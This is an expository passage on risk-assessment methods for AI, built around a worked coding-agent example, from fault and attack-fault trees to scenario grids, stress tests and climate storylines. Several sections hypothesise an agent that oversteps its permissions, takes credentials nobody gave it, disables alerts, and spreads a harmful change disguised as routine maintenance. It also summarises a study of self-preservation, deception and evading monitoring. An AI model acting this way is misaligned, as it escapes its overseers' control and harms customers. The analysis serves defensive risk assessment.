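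The 49 cases in which the alerts worked are near misses for the other customers. A company that has recorded several of them has some evidence about a disaster it has never had. But a tree includes only the barriers the analyst thought of, in the order the analyst chose. This one has no branch in which the agent itself disables the alerts.

Engineers often join a fault tree of causes to an event tree of consequences at a central event, such as a harmful change entering one customer's software. The result is a bow-tie diagram, with causes on the left and consequences on the right.

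### Attacks and accidents in one tree

Security engineers adapted fault trees in the 1990s to make attack trees, whose basic events are steps that an attacker takes. The diagrams look alike, but Kolb and colleagues explain that the arithmetic differs. Suppose either of two independent events, with probabilities 0.1 and 0.2, is enough to cause harm. If both are accidents, the chance of at least one is 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.28. If they are alternative attacks, analysts usually use 0.2, because they assume that the attacker will choose the attack more likely to succeed.

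*Quantitative Security and Safety Analysis with Attack-Fault Trees* (Kumar and Stoelinga, 2017) puts deliberate acts and accidental failures in the same tree. An analyst can use the tree to calculate the most likely attack path or the expected impact, and can set limits on the attacker's time and budget in the analysis. Engineers still use the method, and Pekaric, Raschke and colleagues (2026) describe it as a powerful tool for joint analysis. *Safety-Security Analysis via Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* adds defences to the diagram and uses a network of charging stations as its test case.

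*Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2024) illustrates an attack-fault tree with a bank robbery. The robber needs the alarm disabled and the vault open. Hacking can disable the alarm, and so can a power cut, which may be accidental or caused by the robber. The robber can crack the vault, or the staff may have left it open. The three ways to disable the alarm and two ways to open the vault combine into six minimal cut sets. Two contain only attacks, one contains only accidents, and three contain both.

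Attack-fault trees also have a gate that requires events to happen in a set order, which is useful when a failure has to come before the attack it enables. Another, the functional-dependency gate, makes several events happen as soon as a trigger event does, so it can represent a common cause.

It is less clear how to quantify deliberate acts. The software engineers Steiner and Liggesmeyer assign probabilities to accidental failures but prefer a coarser scale for attacks, such as low, medium and high. The coding-agent figures avoid this problem because they cover only the chance of widespread damage once someone has made a malicious request, not how often people make such requests.

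### When one fault removes two barriers

The figure of 0.0001 for the coding agent is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02. Multiplying these probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent, meaning that one failure doesn't change the probability of the others.

Suppose there is also a 0.01 chance that one faulty software update has removed both the permission limit and the alerts. Assume for simplicity that the agent always spreads the change when the limit is gone. Both barriers then fail if the update was faulty (0.01), or if it was sound and they failed separately (0.99 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.00099). The chance of widespread damage becomes:

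0.1 × (0.01 + 0.00099) = 0.001099, or about 0.0011

This is eleven times as high as before. Out of 10,000 malicious requests, about 11 now damage many firms, and the faulty update accounts for 10 of them. If the agent spread the change only half the time when the limit was gone, the risk would still be about six times the original figure.

Separate records of the two failures would barely reveal the problem. The agent would exceed its permissions in just under 6 per cent of cases instead of 5, and the alerts would fail in just under 3 per cent instead of 2. An analyst who measured these rates accurately and multiplied them would put the chance of both failures at about 0.18 per cent, roughly a sixth of the true figure.

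The faulty update also creates a shorter cut set, consisting of the accepted request and the update. Adding barriers would not block this route if the same update removed them too. Improving the existing barriers would also do little. Halving the separate failure rate of the alerts would reduce total risk by less than 5 per cent, whereas halving the chance of a faulty update would reduce it by about 45 per cent.

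Nuclear engineers sometimes use "common-cause failure" more narrowly. A report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reserves the term for dependent failures whose causes do not appear in the diagram as basic events. Once an analyst has drawn the faulty update, the failures it causes no longer count. Analysts look for the remaining shared causes by listing what the barriers have in common, such as their design, installation or maintenance. For AI systems, that list should include the underlying model. A company that uses the same model to write code and to check it should expect the model to miss some of its own errors.

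### Attackers who wait for a failure

Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that nobody chooses when to attack. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg shows why this matters with a two-component system that shuts down if either component is disabled. Each component has a 0.5 probability of failing at random, and an attacker can disable it only if it has failed in this way and they also spend 10 units on attacking it.

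An attacker who must act before seeing any failures can spend 10 to attack one component, with a 0.5 chance of success, or 20 to attack both, with a 0.75 chance. An attacker who can look first attacks a failed component if there is one and otherwise does nothing. This attacker also has a 0.75 chance of success, but spends at most 10, and 7.5 on average. With a budget of 10, looking first raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.75.

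Timing an attack to coincide with a failure helps much more when failures are rare. A criminal who targets the coding agent at a random moment has a 0.0011 chance of causing widespread damage. A criminal who can tell when the faulty update is in place and waits for it has a 0.1 chance, about ninety times as high. The criminal might detect the update by requesting small, harmless changes and checking whether they appear in other customers' software.

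Kolb and colleagues report that the designers of one kind of combined tree regard an attack as very unlikely to cause disruption if it also needs several improbable, independent accidents. This is true when the attacker can't tell whether the accidents have happened. But an attacker who can watch for them can wait to strike until they happen, so their improbability mainly determines how long the wait will be.

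Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each malicious request had an independent 10 per cent chance of being accepted, ten attempts would give a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. Even this may be too low because, as Touzet and colleagues point out, someone whose first hundred attempts have failed can use what they learned in the next one.

An attacker can also cause the failure, for example by setting off so many false alarms that staff switch off the alerts. Losing the alerts is then part of the attack, so their past rate of accidental failure no longer shows how likely they are to be off.

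Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg's method finds the best trade-offs between cost and success for an attacker who watches. But it assumes that accidental failures are independent of one another, so an analyst would have to add the faulty update to the tree.

### Where trees struggle with learned models

Trees work best for systems assembled from parts. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of electricity supply, where engineers can draw the generators, lines and transformers and combine their failure rates. A trained neural network is harder to divide into parts. It can also change with further training or a new release, and it may fail in ways that the tree omits.

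In the coding-agent tree, the analyst has to fit most of the model's behaviour into one basic event, "agent exceeds its permissions", with a probability of 0.05. That probability covers both mistakes and misalignment, and it may change with the wording of the request. An agent that can get around its permission limit may also be able to get around the alerts, so the two failures might not be independent even without a faulty update.

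This criticism applies less to the rest of the tree. Logins, credentials and alert settings are ordinary engineering, and an analyst can check whether they work. Analysts can therefore still learn a good deal from a tree about the setting where a model operates, even when the figure for the model itself is little more than a guess.

### Harm when every part works

An AI system can cause harm even when none of its components is broken. In an example from Doshi and colleagues, an AI agent manages a user's calendar. The user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a work meeting. The agent correctly moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues about the change, but the email mentions the appointment. This is a technical failure because the developer did not intend the disclosure, even though the calendar and email tools both worked and nobody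 attacked them.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which grew out of Nancy Leveson's work on accidents, is a method for finding harm of this kind. According to the summary in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems begin with inadequate control and unsafe interactions among parts that each work as designed. The analyst lists the losses to avoid and the hazardous states that could lead to them, then draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives.

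For every command in the drawing, the analyst considers four possibilities:

- nobody gives the command when the system needs it;
- someone gives it when it is dangerous;
- it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- it stops too soon or lasts too long.

The analyst then works out how each unsafe command could come about and what rule would prevent it.

Carlucci and colleagues used STPA to study a coding agent inside an imaginary AI company reconstructed from public documents. In their diagram, an oversight team, a software engineer and the agent itself control the company's code. One unsafe command is a shutdown order that arrives after the agent has done the damage. The staff may have understood the danger and then waited for approval, or a warning may have sat in a queue. An analyst who looked only for broken parts could easily miss this delay, because the shutdown command works.

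To cover misuse, the analyst can add an attacker to the diagram. For example, customers give commands to the coding agent, and a request for a change becomes unsafe when it comes from someone who has stolen a customer's account. Kolb and colleagues describe extensions of STPA that examine commands inserted by attackers.

STPA can also uncover a weakness that leads to harm with or without an attacker. The agents in the GitHub and calendar cases could both read private information and send it to unauthorised people. An attacker exploited this in the GitHub case, while the calendar agent caused the same kind of harm by accident. A rule that stops private data from reaching unauthorised people would help in both cases.

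Doshi and colleagues propose that software outside the agent should enforce such rules. They tested the idea on a mathematical model of the calendar agent, using a program that checks every sequence of steps up to a set length. The program quickly found leaks without the rules and found none with them. This is encouraging, but they had not yet built the rules into a working agent, and the rules depend on correct labels for what is private.

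Carlucci and colleagues also used a related technique, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which examines how ordinary variations in people's work can add up to harm. They found a slow-acting common cause in their imaginary company's policies, which determine what the agent may do, how closely people review its code and when alerts go off. Over several months, staff might grant exceptions to permissions, delete alert rules that have never caught anything, and leave review requirements unchanged as the agent produces more code. Each decision may seem reasonable, but together they weaken all the barriers.

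This gradual weakening is hard to draw as a tree because it has no obvious initiating event. Carlucci and colleagues decided against using fault and event trees in their study partly for that reason. Their objection is weaker for the coding-agent case, where the criminal's request is a clear initiating event.

Neither STPA nor FRAM supplies probabilities, so an analyst might notice the faulty update without learning that it makes widespread damage eleven times more likely. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that different analysts would probably draw different control structures and find different hazards. FRAM also assumes that people and systems are working toward the intended result under imperfect conditions, so it does not cover a criminal, or an agent, that adapts to evade the controls. An attack-fault tree is better suited to analyzing the criminal's actions.

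Analysts' tools can also fail or come under attack. Carlucci and colleagues had language models suggest some of their candidate scenarios, and warn that this can skew which scenarios people consider. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applied STPA to AI tools for hazard analysis and found that someone could steer the results by tampering with the description of the system under study. It also found that a tool might fail to log a call to its language model. If both happened together, an attacker could keep a dangerous scenario out of the analysis, and the missing log would make the cause harder to find.

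## Choosing a few scenarios from many combinations

The fault tree for the coding agent gave four combinations of causes, and an analyst could write up all of them. A developer that assesses a whole model faces many more. An appendix to the European Commission's code lists, as possible sources of systemic risk, 14 capabilities, such as planning over long periods; 10 propensities, such as colluding with other AI systems; and 13 affordances and other circumstances, such as access to tools. Taking one entry from each list gives 14 × 10 × 13 = 1,820 combinations. Taking two capabilities instead of one, which can be done in 91 ways, gives 91 × 10 × 13 = 11,830. An analyst who spent an hour on each combination would need about a working year for the 1,820 and more than six years for the 11,830.

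Even the larger figure leaves out the coding-agent case, which uses three entries from the last list: the agent's access, weak oversight and people with a motive to misuse the agent. There are 40,040 ways to combine one capability, one propensity and three entries from the last list, and the lists are explicitly not exhaustive.

These numbers overstate the variety, though. Many combinations describe much the same thing, because one list includes the ability to operate autonomously and another includes the degree of autonomy. Other combinations suggest no event. A developer still has to reduce thousands of combinations to perhaps a dozen scenarios, and the code requires only that the number of scenarios be appropriate.

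### Laying out the possibilities in a grid

Morphological analysis is a way to search so many combinations without relying on whatever comes to mind first. The astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed it in the 1940s and used it to look for new types of jet engine. The analyst gives each factor a column, lists the forms it could take, and makes combinations by taking one entry from each column. A small grid for the coding agent might look like this:

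| Who starts it | What the agent does | What its credentials open | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal with a stolen account | Changes only the requesting customer's software | One customer's software | On |
| An employee with a grudge | Spreads the change by mistake | Every customer's software | Off |
| Nobody: the agent writes a bug | Spreads the change knowingly and disguises it | | |

The grid contains 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 combinations. The next step, cross-consistency assessment, removes the impossible ones. The analyst checks whether each pair of entries from different columns could both be true at once, and removes every combination containing a pair that could not. Here, an agent whose credentials open only one customer's software cannot change other customers' software by mistake. Ruling out that pair removes six combinations and leaves 30.

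This grid has 37 pairs to check and only 36 combinations, so the method saves no work at this size. The code's three lists would need 452 checks for 1,820 combinations, and the saving grows with each added column.

The pair that combines an agent that spreads the change knowingly with credentials that open one customer's software should stay in the grid. It is impossible only if the permission limit works, and an agent that acts knowingly might find and use credentials nobody gave it. An analyst who removes a pair because a safeguard forbids it has assumed that the safeguard holds, but the grid is meant to find technical failures.

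Tom Ritchey, who developed the method further at Sweden's defence research agency, separates pairs of conditions that are logically contradictory from pairs that experience makes implausible and pairs that people merely find undesirable. Because there is so little experience of AI accidents, a logical or physical contradiction is the only safe reason to rule out a pair. For example, an agent might disguise its changes when the alerts are off, even though this seems pointless, because it may not know that nobody is watching.

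Checking entries in pairs can also miss a conflict among three of them, as when an attacker can afford any two of three tools but not all three. A combination that passes is only a consistent list, and somebody still has to work out how one entry leads to the next.

### Two sets of AI scenarios

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) built test scenarios from three factors. The first is one of five motives that conflict with what people intended, such as self-preservation or power-seeking. The second is one of three harmful capabilities: autonomy, cyberattack skills, or abilities relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The third is one of five ways of evading monitoring, such as deception or sabotage.

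Each scenario combines one form of each factor. The researchers designed five scenarios in each of four domains: a model that develops itself beyond its authorised limits, a model that undermines rival agents, a model that pursues hidden aims, and several models that cooperate to get around restrictions. They then made 20 versions of each of the 20 scenarios, changing only surface details such as the task's setting, which gave 400 test cases.

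The three factors allow 5 × 3 × 5 = 75 combinations, so the 20 scenarios cover at most 27 per cent of them. The 400 cases cover no more, because they are versions of the same 20 scenarios. The extra versions help to show whether a result depends on incidental wording, but a developer that counted all 400 cases as separate scenarios would overstate its coverage twentyfold.

Huang and colleagues did not include misuse as a factor because they wanted to study systems that cause harm by themselves, but some of their scenarios come close to it. In one, the agent's instructions tell it to keep a hidden copy of a piece of malware, and a malicious person could easily have written those instructions. Adding a fourth factor for who gave the instructions, with three forms, would turn this into a grid for combined scenarios and raise the number of combinations to 225. In another scenario, an agent tricks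 a second agent into handing over its login token, which is a good reason to keep the disputed pair in the coding-agent grid.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, started instead from six familiar risks: attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyber offence; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental damage; and geopolitical conflict. Chin chose the first three because developers already test for the capabilities behind them. The other three differ in kind, and people increasingly regard them as credible.

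Chin describes each risk along seven dimensions:

- whether anyone intends the harm;
- whether the model succeeds at something harmful or fails at something useful;
- whether people, AI systems or both cause it;
- whether one agent or several are involved;
- whether the path to harm is direct or runs through feedback and cascades;
- whether the harm reaches outsiders;
- whether it is a direct or a secondary effect.

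Six of the dimensions have two values and one has three, so there are 192 combinations. A quarter of these (48) pair intended harm with a failing model, but none of the six risks does. The coding-agent case falls among those 48. Chin acknowledges that the six risks are not exhaustive, that each pathway shows only one way a risk could unfold, and that real risks interact. Still, anyone who selects risks because people commonly discuss them will miss the ones that discussion has overlooked.

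### The reasonable worst case

Governments have had to choose among possible disasters for much longer than AI developers have. The UK government uses "reasonable worst-case scenarios", which *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes as the worst plausible version of each risk once highly unlikely extremes are excluded. The government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published in July, has 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios. With one agreed scenario for each risk, hospitals, councils and companies can prepare for the same event, and officials can compare a flood with a power cut.

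A government document released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) gives four grounds for leaving out a scenario: its likelihood is below 1 in 100,000, its impact is similar to that of a more likely risk, it is too specific to assess, or there is too little evidence about it. All four count against combined scenarios. Every added condition makes a scenario less likely and more specific, there is little evidence about combined scenarios, and an ordinary cyberattack that does the same damage will be chosen instead because it is more likely.

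The Covid-19 pandemic showed how badly this rule can fail. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* describes the two scenarios for human infectious disease in the government's 2019 assessment: an influenza pandemic that would kill 820,000 people, and an outbreak of some other new disease that would kill 200. Neither covered a pandemic of a new disease other than influenza, because officials assumed that influenza could stand for all pandemics. The Inquiry considers that a coronavirus pandemic was foreseeable after the outbreaks of SARS and MERS, two earlier coronavirus diseases. Because they had no scenario for one, officials gave too little thought to the measures it would require, such as large-scale contact tracing.

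The two death tolls also rested on different assumptions about safeguards. The influenza figure of 820,000 excluded the effect of any countermeasures, while the other scenario's figure of 200 assumed that basic contact tracing would control the outbreak. Part of the gap between them therefore came from the safeguards. AI developers can create the same problem if one scenario assumes that a model's refusals work and another does not.

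Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency-planning secretariat from 2016 to 2020, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that several pandemic scenarios would have taken more resources than her office had. This objection is fair if every scenario needs its own full plan, but weaker if officials use the extra scenarios only to check whether the existing plan would still work. The Inquiry sided with the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, an outside review of the government's method, which recommended a range of scenarios for each risk and less emphasis on likelihood. The Inquiry's *About this module* also calls for a wider range of scenarios that represents the different risks.

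Officials can include combinations in a risk assessment by giving them their own category. The UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025), which also uses reasonable worst cases, has "combined events" as one of its seven themes.

AI has no scenario of its own in this system. When someone asked in Parliament in February 2026 whether the next National Risk Register would include loss-of-control scenarios, the minister pointed out that the 2025 register already referred to AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term problem rather than a sudden event (Jarvis, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). The 2026 guide keeps AI in that category but also requires officials to show how AI could worsen sudden events such as cyberattacks. That requirement could cover the criminal who uses a coding agent, but it is less clear that it would cover the agent's own overreach.

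Combined scenarios also raise the small technical problem of which period to use when estimating likelihood. The government uses two years for malicious acts, because such threats change quickly, and five for everything else, so an event that needs both an attack and an accident has no obvious period. The choice affects the estimate, since a steady 10 per cent chance over five years is only about 4 per cent over two.

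### Stress tests, forwards and backwards

Since the 2008 financial crisis, the US Federal Reserve and other regulators have tested whether large banks would still have enough capital in a "severe but plausible" scenario, typically a deep recession with falling house prices. All the banks face the same scenario, so none can pass by choosing an easy one.

However, a scenario can be severe in the wrong direction. In the Federal Reserve's severe scenario for 2022, short-term interest rates stayed near zero. Actual rates rose steeply that year, which cut the value of the bonds held by Silicon Valley Bank. The bank collapsed in March 2023 when depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The 2022 test did not cover that bank, but passing it would have shown little about whether a bank could survive the rise in rates and the withdrawals.

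In 2009, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, also found that banks' own stress tests before the crisis had assumed mild shocks and underestimated how much losses in different markets would coincide. The coding-agent company would make a similar mistake if it tested its permission limit and its alerts separately and never considered the faulty update that removes both.

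A reverse stress test starts with a company's collapse and works back to what could cause it, much as Meta works back from catastrophic outcomes. It has no likelihood cut-off, so it can find routes that a reasonable worst case would exclude. But the analyst may settle for an easy answer, such as that the company would fail if every barrier failed at once, which is true of almost any company. Looking for the route that needs the fewest things to go wrong is more demanding.

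### Two rules on one grid

The reasonable worst case and the reverse stress test yield different scenarios from the 30 combinations in the coding-agent grid. Suppose a harmful change would ruin the company if it ran on most customers' systems for a week. Assume this happens if the agent spreads the change by mistake while the alerts are off, or if it spreads the change and disguises it, which would get past even working alerts. Fifteen of the 30 combinations would then ruin the company.

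To find a reasonable worst case, the company applies the British grounds for exclusion. It has too little evidence about agents that disguise their changes, so it drops the 12 ruinous combinations in which that happens. The remaining three differ only in how the event starts. An ordinary bug would probably do less damage than a change someone designed to be harmful. An employee could do as much damage as a criminal, but the company thinks criminals with stolen accounts are more common. It therefore picks the original coding-agent case, in which a criminal starts the event, the change spreads by mistake, the credentials give access to everything and the alerts stay silent.

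For the reverse stress test, the company counts the unfavourable entries in each ruinous combination. The original case has four, one in each column. But if the agent spreads and disguises the change, the company can be ruined with only two, even though its credentials are properly limited and its alerts are on. Three combinations tie at two, and only one of them involves deliberate misuse by an outsider. In that one, the criminal requests a harmful change, and the agent finds credentials that nobody gave it, installs the change everywhere and labels it as routine maintenance.

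The two choices lead to different repairs. After studying the original case, the company would limit the credentials and switch on the alerts. Neither step would help against the agent that takes other credentials, because that scenario already includes both safeguards. The company would have to protect its stored credentials better, or have a person approve any change that affects several customers. With a small budget, it would be sensible to start with the first two repairs, as those failures are cheap to fix and easy to verify. But a company that used only the reasonable worst case might think no other repairs were needed.

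The result also depends on keeping the pair that was tempting to remove. If the analyst had removed it, the reverse stress test could not have found the scenario with two unfavourable entries.

### Fixing the attacker in advance

Nuclear regulators specify an attacker rather than an event. Their design-basis threat describes the adversary a plant must be able to defeat, including the number of attackers, their weapons and skills, and any help from insiders. The operator then knows what its guards must achieve, and the government takes responsibility for stronger threats, such as a military attack.

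The European Commission's code contains a similar profile, though it is meant for protecting models from theft rather than selecting scenarios. It describes an attacker roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They have substantial infrastructure for cyberattacks but no existing access to the target. A developer could use such a profile to settle which attackers to consider. For example, considering only the criminal would reduce the coding-agent grid from 30 combinations to ten.

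A fixed profile becomes outdated, and AI may speed this up, because ten people with €1 million can do more as their tools improve. It can also exclude real attackers. The criminal with a stolen customer account arguably has existing access, and so may not fit the code's profile. The code covers insiders, both people and AI models, under a separate heading.

The larger problem for combined scenarios is that a threat profile describes only the attacker. Nuclear regulators also define design-basis accidents, but mainly as a separate exercise for safety engineers, so neither may cover an attack on a plant that is already damaged.

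### Spreading the choice and searching by computer

Another approach is to choose scenarios that differ from one another as much as possible. Three scenarios are enough to use every entry in the coding-agent grid at least once, and only 14 would do the same for the code's lists. Covering every entry would prevent a developer from ignoring a whole propensity or affordance.

However, using every entry once covers few combinations. Software testers often require every possible pair of entries to appear in at least one test. This takes nine scenarios for the coding-agent grid and 182 of the 1,820 for the code's lists. 182 scenarios are too many for expert workshops but manageable for automated tests.

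Choosing scenarios for diversity can fail because it treats all differences as equally important. A set can cover many industries and kinds of user even though the same barrier fails in the same way in every scenario. The selection also depends on which factors have columns in the table, and choosing more varied combinations won't reveal a factor that was left out.

Scenario discovery leaves more of the choice to a computer. In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Bryant and Lempert (2010) simulate a plan many times under different assumptions and mark the runs in which it fails. An algorithm then looks for a few conditions that most of the failures share, and those conditions become the scenario. They applied this method to a proposal for the United States to get a quarter of its electricity and motor fuel from renewable sources by 2025, looking for the conditions that would make it very expensive.

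Analysts judge a candidate scenario partly by its coverage, the share of all failures that it includes, and its density, the share of its runs that are failures. Suppose the coding-agent company simulates 1,000 malicious requests under different conditions, and 80 of the runs are failures, meaning that many firms suffer damage. The algorithm finds a scenario in which staff take more than six hours to respond and the agent can reach more than ten customers. This scenario contains 100 runs, of which 60 are failures, so its coverage is 60/80, or 75 per cent, and its density is 60/100, or 60 per cent. If the company raises the response-time threshold from six hours to twelve, 40 runs remain and 36 are failures. Density rises to 90 per cent, but coverage falls to 45 per cent. The company has to decide which of the two measures matters more for its purposes.

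This method suits combined scenarios well, because the computer can find that slow staff and broad access are dangerous together even if each looks tolerable alone. But a density of 90 per cent does not mean the plan will probably fail, because the analyst chose the range of conditions to explore, and some of them may almost never occur. The simulation also needs some way to represent the AI model. A developer could instead run the real agent in a sandbox, which would be more realistic but much slower, and would still be only a laboratory test.

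### When developers choose their own tests

A developer that selects its own scenarios may select those its safeguards already handle. This can happen even when the developer is honest, because staff know most about the attacks they have prepared for and can describe them in the most detail.

Something similar happened in Britain, where the department responsible for each risk specified the scenario for it. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, the government repeatedly claimed in its assessments from 2008 to 2019 that the health department had a national plan for SARS. The scenario for a small outbreak looked manageable partly because of this claim. When the Inquiry asked for the plan, it received only interim plans from individual health agencies, and it is not satisfied that a national plan ever existed.

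One remedy is for the developer to deposit its grid with an outside body before testing, along with its reasons for ruling out each excluded pair and its rule for choosing scenarios. It could add scenarios later but not remove any. This would stop it from dropping a scenario after a bad result, but it could still write a convenient rule at the start. For example, a company that suspected its agent of disguising changes might exclude that scenario by requiring strong evidence for every scenario, knowing that it had never looked for any.

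A random draw is harder to manipulate. If the company's safeguards cannot handle three of the 30 combinations in the grid, five drawn at random have a 43 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and ten have a 72 per cent chance. Some effort will be wasted on dull cases, so a random draw works best alongside another rule.

The other remedy is to let outsiders choose the scenarios, as happens in banking when regulators write them. British officials now have panels from industry, universities, charities and local bodies review each risk. But outsiders can share the insiders' blind spots. Experts throughout the Western world had advised that influenza was the greatest pandemic threat, and the British scenarios followed the advice of an expert committee. The committee had warned that it could not estimate the likelihood or severity of a new disease outbreak that departed from the pattern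 of SARS, but the health department still based its only scenario for new diseases on SARS. Outside selectors should therefore see which scenarios and warnings the developer discarded, and at least some of the selectors should disagree with the prevailing view.

A developer that knows the exact scenarios can adjust its safeguards to them, so fixing everything in advance somewhat undermines honest testing. The developer and an outside body could agree openly on the grid and the selection rule, and the outside body could then choose the scenarios privately and reveal them only when testing begins. The outside body would need detailed knowledge of permissions, alerts and internal procedures, which companies are reluctant to share. Without it, the body could not know that the coding agent's credentials open every customer's software, and would see the criminal's request as a problem for only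 one customer.

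## Narratives and storylines

A combination picked from a grid is only a list of conditions. One of the ruinous combinations for the coding agent has a criminal with a stolen account, an agent that spreads the criminal's change by mistake, credentials that open every customer's software, and alerts that are off. To turn this list into a narrative, the writer has to decide when the alerts were turned off, why the agent treated other customers' software as part of its task, and who could have stopped the spread.

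Trees also leave most of these questions open. An event tree puts the barriers in order but treats each one as either holding or failing, while real barriers often work too slowly. For example, an alert sent at 2 a.m. does little good if nobody reads it until 8 a.m.

Trees also tend to omit people's reasons for acting, which can show whether two events coincided by chance. A criminal who attacks while alerts are off for maintenance may have read about the maintenance on the company's website and waited for it.

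The drawback of a narrative is that it follows a single route. The coding-agent tree has four minimal cut sets, and a narrative covers one of them in detail, so it makes sense to choose among the cut sets before writing narratives.

### From grids to stories at Shell

The American strategist Herman Kahn made scenarios a planning tool in the 1950s and 1960s, with accounts of how a nuclear war might begin and unfold. Planners at the oil company Shell later took up his approach. Wack, who led much of the work at Shell, describes it in *Scenarios* (1985).

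Shell's planners first tried a two-by-two grid of scenarios at the company's French subsidiary. Natural gas could be plentiful or scarce, and France could keep or relax the rules that favoured its national oil companies. The four combinations produced only obvious strategies that conflicted with one another. In 1971 the planners wrote four more scenarios for the whole company, varying economic growth, oil taxes and the use of coal and nuclear power. Each scenario was internally consistent, but Shell's top managers could not act on any of them.

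The planners then studied who would make the decisions and what they wanted. They expected Iran's reserves to start shrinking after about five years, and concluded that Iran would then prefer higher prices to higher production. Saudi Arabia would soon earn more than it could usefully spend, so its government had good reason to leave oil in the ground. According to Wack, no exporter had both ample reserves and a strong need for the money. A shortage now seemed almost inevitable, rather than one possibility among several.

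In September 1972 the planners presented a group of scenarios in which supply broke down in 1975. The crisis came about two years earlier, in the autumn of 1973.

Shell's planners also presented scenarios in which nothing went badly wrong, partly to show how much luck these required. The "three-miracles" scenario needed huge oil discoveries, exporters who were happy to drain their reserves, and no war or accident that required spare capacity. Shell's exploration staff gave each oil region a 30 per cent chance of yielding enough, but thought it very unlikely that all of them would. An AI developer could likewise list everything that has to go right for its agent to stay harmless for a year.

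The following year the planners added "phantom" scenarios, in which the crisis came five or fifteen years late, to measure how much Shell would regret preparing too early. The coding-agent company would regret very little if it limited the agent's credentials and no criminal ever tried to misuse the agent.

According to Harvard Business Review (2013), scenario planning in Shell's style was never really about predicting the future. Wack judged scenarios by whether managers changed what they did, and by that test the 1972 scenarios mostly failed, since no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on them. Wack had an interest in presenting the method well, so this admission is more credible than his account of its successes.

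### A flood in the Alps

Climate scientists have developed a version of the method for physical events. In *Storylines*, Shepherd, Boyd and colleagues (2018) define a storyline as a "physically self-consistent unfolding" of events that have happened or plausibly could. They examine what drives the events and how plausible each driver is, without assigning the storyline a probability in advance. A workshop report by the World Climate Research Programme (WCRP, 2019) adds that storylines depend on stated assumptions and consist of causal arguments. *Varieties of approaches to constructing physical climate storylines*, by Baldissera Pacchetti, Coulter and colleagues, finds that scientists use the term for several approaches with different aims.

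Shepherd and colleagues illustrate the idea with a flood in Switzerland. On 8 October 2011 a cold front arrived, and over the next two days northerly winds piled up snow in the Alps. On 10 October a warm front followed, along with an atmospheric river (a long, narrow band of very moist air) that flowed straight at the mountains. The warmth melted the snow while heavy rain fell, and the water from both caused floods and mudflows that blocked roads and a tunnel.

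The order was essential, because there would have been much less snow for the rain to melt if the warm front had come first. Slopes facing southeast received more than three times as much rain and snow as those facing northwest, because of a local pattern of air circulation. Weather models could not reproduce this pattern, so forecasters missed the event.

Scientists can rerun the same storyline in a warmer climate. Warmer air holds more moisture, so the same winds would bring more rain. Such events should become rarer in autumn and more common in winter, when the ground may be frozen and more of the water runs off. But winter snow is colder and needs more heat to melt, which could reduce the flooding. Engineers can't tell from the storyline alone which effect would be larger, but they can see what to measure. After the 2011 flood, the Swiss built a dyke to protect the tunnel and reshaped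 the river to reduce flooding.

### The argument for leaving out the probability

Shepherd and colleagues begin by arguing that the evidence cannot support a probability. Climate scientists often run many models and treat the spread of results as a range of likelihoods. Shepherd (2017), in *Communicating uncertainty in circulation aspects of climate change*, sees no obvious basis for this, and many of the models share the same errors. Averaging the models doesn't help either, because it hides the differences between them. The University of Reading's *Storylines of regional climate change* points out that some models project more drying at 2 degrees of warming than others do at 4.

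One objection is that anyone who acts on a storyline is relying on a probability anyway. A city that builds one flood wall rather than another has judged, at least roughly, which flood is more likely or would be worse. Kaplan and Garrick would ask the city to state its degree of confidence. This objection is strong when someone has to choose between two repairs, but weaker earlier, when nobody yet knows what could go wrong. Swiss civil-protection planners take a middle course by rating plausibility in words, for example by stating that at least one similar event has happened somewhere in the world.

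The argument also requires analysts to separate what they understand well from what they don't. Climate scientists understand fairly well how warming affects heat and moisture, but they are much less certain how it changes the winds. They can therefore assume a particular wind pattern and ask how much worse warming would make the resulting storm. But heat and wind affect each other, so the division is imprecise, as Shepherd and colleagues concede.

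This part of the method applies to AI better than one might expect. As with fault trees, analysts can check logins, credentials and alerts even when they cannot predict what an agent or a criminal will do. For example, they can assume the agent will try to spread a change, then work out with fair confidence how far its credentials would let it go. This fails if the agent can obtain new credentials, because its behaviour then changes the part of the system the analysts thought was fixed.

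Storylines also make it easier to study compound events, in which several conditions that may be unremarkable on their own cause severe damage together. Statisticians need long records to estimate how often such conditions coincide, but the writer of a storyline can start from the damage and work backward. For example, planners on the upper Colorado River tested their water supply against a "hotter and drier" future. They also adjusted their water model for dust on the snow, beetle infestations and wildfires, because these could accompany the heat. A writer imagining a more capable coding agent could likewise ask what else would change, such as how closely staff checked its work. But writers can connect almost any two things, so they need a way to reject bad connections.

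Climate scientists can rely largely on physical laws to judge whether a storyline is plausible. Theory suggests that extreme rainfall could increase by about 7 per cent for each degree of warming, so a storyline with a far larger increase needs an explanation. The British water industry studied future storms using theory, detailed models and comparisons with other climates, and all three gave broadly consistent results.

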